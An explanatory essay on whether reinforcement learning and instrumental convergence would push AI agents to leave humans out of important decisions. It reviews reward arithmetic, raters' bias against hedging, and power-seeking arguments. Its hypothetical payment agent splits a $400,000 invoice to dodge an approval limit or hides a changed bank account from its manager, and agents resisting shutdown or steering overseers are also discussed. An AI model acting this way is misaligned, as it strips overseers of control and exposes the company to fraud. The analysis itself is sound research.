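# Would AI systems be incentivized to exclude humans from important decisions?

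## What it means to exclude humans from a decision, and how AI agents are trained

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. Developers build agents for uses such as software engineering, customer service and office work. They increasingly train these agents with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behavior more likely when it is followed by a higher score. The score often depends on whether the agent finished the task. Consulting a person can take time or use up some of the agent's available steps. Researchers disagree about whether this training would lead AI systems to make important decisions without the people who ought to make them.

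An AI agent in a company's accounts department might receive a $400,000 invoice in a regular supplier's name. The bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file. The supplier may have changed banks, or the invoice may be fraudulent. The agent has access to the payment system, so it can send the payment, ask the finance manager first, or decline to pay. Company rules leave any payment above $50,000 to the finance manager, so this is a reserved decision, meaning one that the user or the law has kept for a person.

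It is also a high-stakes decision, because the sum is large and money sent to a fraudster is hard to get back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists unauthorized financial transactions among the harms that agents may cause, alongside deleted files and leaked private data. An agent also makes many small choices alone, such as how to word a covering email, and few managers would want to hear about those.

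### Forms of human input

Human input is any point at which a person informs, approves, vetoes, corrects or stops what an agent does. Some forms give the person more control than others, and the difference is clearest when the person is unavailable.

| Form of input | What the finance manager can do | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read that the payment went out | The payment stands |
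| Being consulted | Give facts or advice about the new account | The agent decides alone |
| Approval | Say yes or no before the money moves | No payment goes out |
| Veto | Block a payment that the agent has announced | The payment goes out after a waiting period |
| Stopping the agent | Shut the agent off, whatever it is doing | The agent carries on |

Only approval keeps the money in the bank while the manager is on holiday.

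Real systems combine these forms. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

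The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's outputs, override or disregard them, and intervene. People can have these abilities whether or not the agent has to ask before acting.

A person can end up excluded from a decision in three ways, and the payment records may look much the same after each. In the first, the agent treats the invoice as a task to finish and pays it without asking the manager. This doesn't require a plan to avoid the manager, since the agent may not have noticed that the decision mattered. Feng and colleagues point out that even an agent instructed to seek approval for consequential actions may find it hard to tell which actions those are.

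An agent may also act to prevent humans from interfering. It could split the invoice into nine payments of less than $50,000 each, or request approval in a message that leaves out the change of bank account. Alternatively, the deployer, here the company using the agent, may remove the approval step by raising the limit or switching off the approval screen. The agent then does what its owners set it up to do. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. An auditor who finds only that nobody approved the payment can't tell whether to retrain the agent, distrust it or blame the settings.

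### Three meanings of "incentive"

The word "incentive" can mean what training reinforces, what an agent has reason to do given its goals, or what benefits developers and users. Switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" when a behavior would improve the learner's performance, "revealed" when the learner would acquire the behavior at a rate better than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" when the learner actually performs it. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, driving away the unpredictable ones would improve the score. That incentive is present from the start, but a learning algorithm that doesn't register how its choices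 affect who stays may not respond to it.

The researchers built small test environments with a shortcut of this kind. Ordinary learning algorithms generally kept to the intended solution. But when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-performing learners, the shortcut could become common, even though performance was measured the same way. So whether a training process produces a behavior depends on more than how well the behavior would score.

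*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an agent's own reasons with diagrams that show which quantities influence which others. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if the agent can affect its own success by influencing that thing. For a recommender that aims at clicks, the test is whether the number of clicks would change if the recommended post stayed the same but the user's opinion were what a different post would have produced. If so, the recommender has an incentive to shape opinions, whatever its designers wanted.

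In the payment case, an agent whose goal is to get the invoice settled has a reason to influence the manager's answer, because the answer decides whether that happens, while an agent whose goal is to do what the manager wants has a reason to find out the answer. The analysis assumes that the agent has a given goal and pursues it well. It does not establish which goal, if any, training produces.

Businesses have a commercial incentive to exclude humans from decisions because a manager's hours cost money and customers like fast service. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agent developers largely measure success by task outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate concern.

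These incentives can occur separately because training acts on behavior, and different internal causes can produce the same behavior. The Alignment Forum essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes a pattern triggered in certain situations from a motivation, which favors actions that it "believes" will lead to some result. Reinforcement can strengthen either one. An accounts agent with only a habit of paying matched invoices might skip the manager every day and still have no reason to resist when the manager steps in. The essay also argues that the motivations training favors most are generally not the ones the developer intended, because an imperfect reward is sometimes higher for breaking an instruction than for following it.

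A company's financial incentives can also differ from the incentives its agent was trained on. A company that could lose $400,000 wants its agent to ask about the bank account, even if no training task penalized the agent for such a loss. If the same company is short of staff, it might turn off approvals even though training had made the agent willing to ask.

### From predicting text to finishing tasks

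Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Predicting well requires learning more than language. To continue a worked multiplication, for example, the model has to learn the method of multiplication. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

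Next, developers collect demonstrations of good answers and successful task runs and train the model to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon that used about nine million samples, nearly 40 percent of which showed general agent work such as using software tools.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward, which is the score that training assigns to an attempt. RLHF suits tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training as the common pipeline of frontier models.

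For many other tasks, a program can check the model's work, for example by running tests on its code or comparing its answer with a known solution. Developers can then reward the model without asking for anyone's opinion. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), judged that RL on such tasks became the new major stage of training in 2025. The K2-Horizon team trained agents this way by letting the model act in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), with a search engine, or in conversation with a simulated user (a language model playing the human). A verifier scored the result, and training reinforced successful behavior.

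The simulated user is the only "person" such an agent can consult during training, so the simulated user's behavior matters. In K2-Horizon's tool-use tasks, it answers clarifying questions and supplies further details. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not Every User Says It All* that simulated users are almost always cooperative and fully informative, whereas real users forget a constraint or answer half of a two-part question.

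The order of the stages varies. Chang and colleagues placed RLHF last, after all the agent training. The K2-Horizon team trained separate RL specialists for five fields, merged them into one model, and finished with another round of imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes frontier training as a loop in which each stage produces material for the next.

### Episodes, rewards and advantages

An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one episode. An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent succeeded, not on the steps it took. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an agent has to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks in a simulated music service. When the episode ends, a program checks the service's database and returns 1 if the final state meets the criteria and 0 if it does not. Other developers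 modify this scheme. For example, the reward for K2-Horizon's tool-use specialist allows partial credit and includes small penalties for malformed or repeated tool calls.

The learning signal comes from comparing attempts with one another. For each tool-use task, the K2-Horizon team had the model make 128 attempts, and then computed an advantage for each one: how much better it scored than the rest of its group. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's spread:

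$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage makes the agent's choices in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the agent succeeds six times, each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rare.

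When all the attempts in a group score the same, there is nothing to compare. The K2-Horizon team discarded such groups. *VERPO* (2026) uses a version of the formula without the division, which makes every advantage in such a group zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds even if all the attempts were wrong. The comparison can respond only to differences in reward, however much the attempts differed along the way.

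The standard method also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt. It gives every turn the same advantage so, as Bao and colleagues put it, a turn that asks the user for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search.

High-stakes decisions often have consequences that appear only after the episode is over, too late to affect the score. Suppose developers trained the accounts agent the way Chang and colleagues trained theirs, with a program that looks in the company's books for an invoice marked as paid. An attempt that paid the supplier and an attempt that paid a fraudster would both score 1, unless the program also checked the bank account. A real company might not discover the fraud until weeks later, when the supplier called to ask where its money was.

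## The view that rewarding finished tasks teaches agents not to ask

The simplest reason to expect AI agents to leave people out of decisions is that asking can lower their reward in training. If the reward depends only on whether the agent succeeds at a task, and asking a person a question uses up turns it could have spent on the task, then attempts without questions will tend to score higher. Training will make such attempts more common, even if the developers didn't intend this.

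In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed when it isn't justified. They argue that this incentive starts in training and that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reinforce it. Each step of their argument depends on an assumption that holds for only some training tasks.

### What the checker leaves out

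The argument first assumes that the reward depends only on the result. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, builds some of the training tasks for its Composer 2.5 model this way. An agent deletes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. The model being trained then has to write the feature again, and the tests determine its reward. They check whether the new code works, not whether the model asked anyone what the feature was for.

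Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian find the same gap in AgentBench, a benchmark for agents. Its database tasks compare the final state of a table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that verified the number first. AgentBench tests agents rather than training them, but developers use the same kind of check as a reward in training, as Chang and colleagues did with the playlist task.

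A second assumption is that the checker either doesn't detect the worst consequences of acting alone or scores them no lower than an ordinary failure. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Training on those scores would discourage the two equally. The assumption holds less often in programming, where tests catch many of the mistakes that a question might have prevented, than in payments, where a recipient may turn out weeks later to be a fraudster.

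### What a question costs

An agent can lose reward by consulting a person, through delay, lost turns or a penalty. Turn limits are one reason. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) ends every training conversation after 20 turns, which is probably plenty for booking a restaurant and a train. Limits can matter more on longer tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent that uses extra turns to check its work risks reaching the step limit and getting no credit.

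Some training methods also penalize extra turns directly. Bao and colleagues propose a method that gives separate credit to individual turns. In that part of the signal, a success loses 5 percent of its value for each further turn it takes to reach. Suppose a question raises an agent's chance of success from 80 to 84 percent and takes one extra turn. Asking it very slightly lowers the expected return, from 0.80 to 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.798.

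If the turn limit is generous and a late success counts as much as an early one, asking a question does not reduce the agent's reward, so this step of the argument fails.

### Training without anyone to ask

An agent can't learn when to consult people if its training tasks contain no people. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* why coding models often train on such tasks. Developers can accurately simulate the computer the agent will work on, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate.

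The tasks may also leave agents nothing to ask about. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* that the makers of existing datasets deliberately wrote prompts complete enough for an agent to solve the task from the first message. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) similarly observe in *Abstain-R1* that most RL for reasoning assumes every problem has a solution.

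Adding a simulated user helps only if that user sometimes leaves things out. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports tests of one agent, running on GPT-5.5, with a range of simulated users. The simulated users' most common fault was disclosing information too early, which happened in 480 cases. In another 134 cases, the user strayed from its assigned goal. Straying cut the agent's pass rate by about 52 percentage points on average, while early disclosure cut it by 4. A developer who judged simulated users by the agent's performance would therefore hardly notice the early disclosures. In the payment example, a user that disclosed too early would mention the supplier's new bank in the opening message, and the agent would have no reason to ask.

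### The payment example in numbers

Suppose the accounts agent trains on many invoices like the one for $400,000. If it pays without asking, the checker accepts 80 percent of its attempts. If it asks the finance manager first, the manager's answer raises that to 84 percent, but a tenth of these attempts run out of turns before the agent can finish. Paying without asking also carries a 0.5 percent chance of a loss as bad as 100 successes are good, and the checker never records that loss. These figures are invented, and the loss figure could easily be larger or smaller.

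| | Pay without asking | Ask the manager first |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if the attempt finishes | 80% | 84% |
| Attempts that run out of turns | 0% | 10% |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756 |
| Average unscored loss | 0.005 × 100 = 0.50 | 0 |
| Average value to the company | 0.30 | 0.756 |

Asking is worth about two and a half times as much to the company as paying without asking, but it earns 0.044 less reward per attempt, and training depends only on the reward.

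### What one update does

Early in training, the agent might ask in about half of its attempts. In a group of eight attempts, for example, it might pay at once in four and succeed every time. In the four where it asks, it might succeed three times and run out of turns once while waiting for the manager.

Seven successes in eight give a mean reward of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. By the formula in the previous section, each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.875) / 0.33, or about +0.38, and the one failure has an advantage of about −2.65. The average for the four attempts that paid at once is +0.38. For the four that asked it is

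$$\frac{3 \times 0.38 - 2.65}{4} \approx -0.38$$

Training therefore makes the agent more likely to pay at once and less likely to ask. Three of the four questions led to a success, but the single failure outweighs them. Its advantage of −2.65 applies to every turn in the failed attempt, including a question that may have been sensible.

Real groups would vary more. With success rates of 80 and 75.6 percent, and four attempts of each kind, paying at once would succeed more often in about 39 percent of groups and asking in about 27 percent, with ties in the rest. The pressure against asking would therefore show only over many updates. It may also reinforce itself. As questions become rarer, more groups contain no attempts that ask, and comparing attempts that never asked can't show that a question would have helped.

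### Why a guess never scores worse than stopping

Sometimes the accounts agent should stop and leave the invoice with the manager. Deference means leaving a decision to a person when the agent could have made it. If a checker tests whether the invoice was paid, deference scores 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyze this kind of scoring for models that answer questions. Their grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, then the expected scores are

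$$\text{answering: } p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p \qquad \text{abstaining: } 0$$

Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero. A student is in the same position on an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

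However, a question is not an abstention if the manager replies, because the agent can then pay the invoice and score 1. The outcome then depends on the trade-offs worked through above. The proof applies to an agent that stops, or that asks when nobody is there to answer. In those cases, the disadvantage doesn't depend on a turn limit or particular figures. These cases also matter a good deal for reserved decisions, where the agent should wait if the manager is absent.

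Even a reward designed to teach abstention can favor guessing. To discourage unnecessary refusals, Liang and colleagues subtract 1 when their model says "I don't know" to a problem that has a solution, but they subtract nothing for a wrong answer. On problems without a solution, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and a further 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. For a model that would solve half of the solvable problems and always correctly explain what the unsolvable ones are missing, abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the model is more than 60 percent sure that a problem has no solution.

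### What raters prefer

RLHF could discourage questions in another way, because its reward is based on how people rate a model's responses. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that raters tend to prefer confident responses that complete the task over hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference.

In an earlier paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that models of the time so often presumed what a user meant, rather than asking, because of how their replies were rated. Raters usually compare single replies, so they don't see what a question would have led to. If a user asks about "football", which might mean either of two sports, a full answer about one of them looks finished, while asking which sport the user means looks like a delay. As a remedy, the researchers tested judging a question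 by the answer that eventually followed it.

There is little evidence about questions themselves. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected replies, and found questions in 13.77 percent of the preferred replies and 18.35 percent of the rejected. But UltraFeedback is synthetic, so the difference doesn't show what human raters prefer.

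The evidence about hedging is better. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that in several preference datasets, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Raters slightly preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatically certain ones. The bias against doubt was small in the ratings but large in a reward model trained on these datasets. For questions about capital cities, the model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged answers an average of −1.86.

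Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model alongside four newer ones. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at identifying it fell by 22.6 percent on average. So the bias persists in models newer than those in which researchers first measured it. These results support the claim about questions only indirectly, though, because an agent that hedges still gives an answer, while one that asks may not.

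### From training tasks to high-stakes work

In training, the invoice is fake and a program plays the manager. The argument's final assumption is that an agent that has learned to finish such tasks alone will also finish them alone when the money is real.

Habits of this kind can carry over to new settings. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes a model trained to ask useful questions in a question-answering setting. The researchers then tested it, with no further training, as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. Under two versions of the instructions, the trained model completed 34 and 32 percent of the shop's tasks, compared with 13 and 12 percent for the original model, and it asked fewer questions per conversation. A habit of not asking might carry over in the same way, although the experiment did not test that.

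Telling a model that the stakes are high may not change its behavior. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, and let them abstain without penalty. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of the answers wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed either rate.

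Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewarded any answer over no answer. That explanation fits the results, but they tested finished models and did not vary how the models were trained. The stakes were also described only in a line of the instructions. An agent with access to a payment system has more information, such as the size of the sum and a company rule about who may approve it.

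### Where the chain breaks

The reward favors asking as soon as a question raises the chance of success by more than it costs. If $d$ is the share of asking attempts that run out of turns, asking earns more when

$$(1 - d) \times P(\text{success after asking}) > P(\text{success without asking})$$

In the payment example, asking does slightly worse than not asking. It would do better if fewer than about 5 percent of the attempts ran out of turns, or if the manager's answers raised the success rate above 89 percent, and either would be a small change.

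Many tasks are impossible to do well without asking a question. In the experiments of *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an agent must work out which object a user means. A model left to its natural behavior asked questions in 51.9 percent of the episodes that needed none, and failed to ask in 73.9 percent of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.486 on average, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking. One trained policy asked in every ambiguous episode and in no others, and scored 0.938. Asking also helped in programming tasks when Sun and colleagues made the prompts vague. Letting the agent consult a simulated user raised its score from about 44 to 64.5 out of 100. In a version without a penalty for burdensome questions, the agent asked more of them as training went on.

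Gains like these depend on asking well. Bao and colleagues hid parts of a simulated user's replies and told the agent that replies might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a reply with gaps, but its success rate barely changed. A single request at the right point improved it far more. An agent that asks badly at first might therefore stop asking before it learns to ask well. Acikgoz and colleagues doubt that simple outcome rewards can teach agents to ask good questions, so they reward the questions directly.

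Questions about permission are a harder case. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish an agent that lacks information from one that lacks authorization. Information can help the agent pass the checker. But if the accounts agent already knows everything it needs and wants only the manager's approval, a "yes" leaves its success rate at 80 percent. Because a tenth of the attempts would still run out of turns, asking would earn an average reward of 0.72, compared with 0.80 for paying at once. Even if no attempts ran out of turns, asking would only match paying at once. The pressure against asking is thus strongest where a company has reserved a decision for a person who would usually agree.

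The reward can also favor asking if it penalizes the harm heavily enough. Suppose the checker caught every payment to a fraudster and marked it as an ordinary failure. Paying at once would then earn 0.795, still more than the 0.756 for asking. Asking earns more once the penalty for a loss exceeds the reward for about nine successes, which is far below the true cost of 100.

Rare losses are also hard to learn from, because most groups of attempts would contain none. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of a loss, only 4 percent of groups of eight would contain one. Even in groups of 128, the size the K2-Horizon team used, about half would contain none.

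Penalties are easier to set for common errors. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of $\lambda$, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above $\lambda / (1 + \lambda)$, so the threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. Without a penalty, about 15 percent of the model's answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2 percent, and the model abstained mostly on the hard puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

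Composer, a commercial coding agent, made a similar mistake. Jackson and colleagues trained it on the reactions of real users, with part of the reward based on its edits to the users' code. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the team noticed and changed the reward.

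## The view that capable agents would have their own reasons to keep humans out

If the accounts agent skips the finance manager only out of habit, it has no reason to resist when the manager steps in. An agent that pursues a goal and can plan ahead might have a reason to, because the manager can stop it from reaching the goal. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that almost any goal would give an agent this reason. A capable agent might then try to limit human control even if its training never discouraged it from asking questions. Critics mostly accept that an agent would often benefit from more control, but doubt that agents will therefore seek it.

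### A veto as an obstacle

The idea goes back at least to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. Its opening example is a robot built to play chess. Unless the designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviors, because they help the robot win games, which it can't do if it is switched off.

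The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. Bostrom lists several that would help with a wide range of final goals, including staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Human control directly threatens the first two, since people who control an agent can shut it off or retrain it to pursue different goals.

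Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, concentrates on the human power to override an agent. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose the accounts agent wants the invoice settled and would manage it with probability $p$ if nobody intervened. If the manager blocks a fraction $q$ of payments, whatever their merits, the agent's chance of success is

$$(1 - q) \times p$$

With $p$ at 90 percent and $q$ at 10 percent, the agent's chance of success falls to 81 percent. The loss would be the same if the goal were to publish a report or cure a disease, so the agent has some reason to make the veto less likely whatever its goal.

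An agent could keep humans out of decisions without hurting anyone. Clark points out that it might make itself indispensable or influence the people who hold the veto, depending on the downsides of each method. Even an agent that wanted people to live well, and so had a strong reason not to harm them, might arrange things so that they never overruled it.

The argument depends on the agent treating its goal as settled and seeing no value in correction. Suppose the agent wants the real supplier to get the money, and the manager catches and redirects exactly the tenth of payments that would otherwise go wrong. The manager's veto then raises the agent's chance of success from 90 to 100 percent. In the off-switch game, a mathematical model of an agent unsure what its user wants, the agent can likewise gain by letting the user stop it. Clark accepts that researchers dispute how often AI systems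 hold settled goals, and that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers that because certain things would help most agents, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take time and probably fail. Gallow adds that the phrase "will be incentivised" makes this problem easy to miss, since it can mean either that having something would be useful or that trying to get it would be rational.

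Gaining power or resources can take too much time and effort to be worthwhile for an agent with an ordinary task. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk. Similarly, an accounts agent that wanted an invoice settled quickly would gain little from spending a long time weakening the company's controls. But it could split the invoice into nine small payments in seconds. The objection is therefore weaker when the agent has a quick and easy way around the human.

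Another criticism is that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals from change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to something it wants. If this is right, an agent could accept retraining without being irrational. That doesn't mean it would, since an agent still pursuing a goal can foresee that retraining would leave the work undone.

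### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built these ideas into a complete argument for catastrophe, while trying to avoid the assumption that AI systems maximize a mathematical function. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents it, the argument makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
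2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

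Carlsmith gives each premise a probability. The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, so an agent with a bad objective will generally have some reason to gain and keep power.

Thorstad replies that the argument needs a much stronger claim than its supporters defend. Even if power would help many agents, it doesn't follow that many would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI agent could similarly have several goals, some of which limit how it pursues the others.

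Catastrophe requires the third claim to be true, but people could lose control of important decisions even if only the second is. An agent could hide a change of bank account from the finance manager without wanting power over humanity, if it cared more about completing the payment than about the manager's right to refuse. Thorstad's doubts about extreme power-seeking therefore don't rule this out. The bank example still applies, though, since an agent that valued following the company's rules might leave the decision with the manager even if that hindered its task.

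### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a form of the convergence claim for idealized agents. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose among three other final states. The agent cares only about which final state it reaches.

If nothing is known about the agent's goal, each of the four final states is equally likely to be the one it values most. Three of the four lie beyond the junction, so the probability that running is the best choice is

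$$P(\text{keep running is optimal}) = \frac{3}{3 + 1} = 75\%$$

If there were 99 final states beyond the junction instead of three, the probability would be 99 percent. The agent keeps running because shutdown would rule out most of the things it might want, so it doesn't need a desire to survive.

The theorem doesn't require goals to be equally likely, because it compares how many goals favor each option. Any four values, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other states has it in the remaining 18. The proof takes each order in which shutdown is best and swaps shutdown's value with that of one particular state beyond the junction, which produces an order in which running is best. Each order that favors shutdown is therefore paired with its own order that favors running, and some orders that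 favor running are left over.

Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals from a given state:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_R \left[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$ now, and $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can collect from there onward. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the average runs over possible reward functions. If the value of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

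These results hold under several conditions:

- **The environment.** It has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- **The agent.** It acts optimally for its reward function. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained systems rarely do so in complex environments.
- **The options.** The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabeling some states would make the smaller set part of the larger. For the result about which action is best, the agent must also have no other route to the states that the two actions lead to.
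- **The time horizon.** The general result about avoiding shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. In the example above, an agent that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the junction itself. If the rewards of those two states were drawn in the same way, it would be as likely to prefer one as the other.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the future would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But they said they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power, as they define it, would disempower others. Under their definition, even an agent that wants to help people gains power whenever it becomes better able to help.

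### Counting goals

Thorstad argues that the result depends on how one divides up the states. In Thorstad's example, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains enough states, the same theorem implies that most goals favor entering it.

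Suppose that, in the small example, ten final states count as shutdown and differ only in which picture the screen shows. Ten of the 13 final states are then shutdowns, so an agent with a random goal would choose to shut down about 77 percent of the time. If this is a good prediction, designers could make agents more likely to shut down just by adding more pictures. The reply that no sensible agent would care about the pictures depends on an assumption about what agents value, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

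Gallow tests the convergence claim by assuming that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. For any two options in a single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options, or a series of decisions, the agent somewhat favors choices that leave less to chance, lead to more choices later, or preserve its current desires. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology.

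One of Gallow's examples shows that having more choices later is different from staying alive. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more of its possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably risk its life. The bias toward preserving desires is more worrying for human control because, as Gallow accepts, it may make an agent less likely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

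Clark answers Gallow without appealing to random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown prevents the agent from achieving it, however common or rare such goals are. This restores the incentive to avoid shutdown, but only for agents with such goals, and it doesn't show whether the incentive would outweigh an agent's other reasons.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly defends the convergence claim against Gallow and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example, an accounts agent might have to choose between wider payment permissions and the manager's trust, and which is more useful depends on its goal. The claim predicts more about an agent that could realistically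 escape all human control than about one with access to a single company's payment system, because the former has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

### Random goals and trained goals

Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have grown up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would multiply the number of bad sets of values without making Thorstad any more likely to hold one. Similarly, the 18 orders that favor running are weak evidence about an agent whose training has taught it to accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good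 reward.

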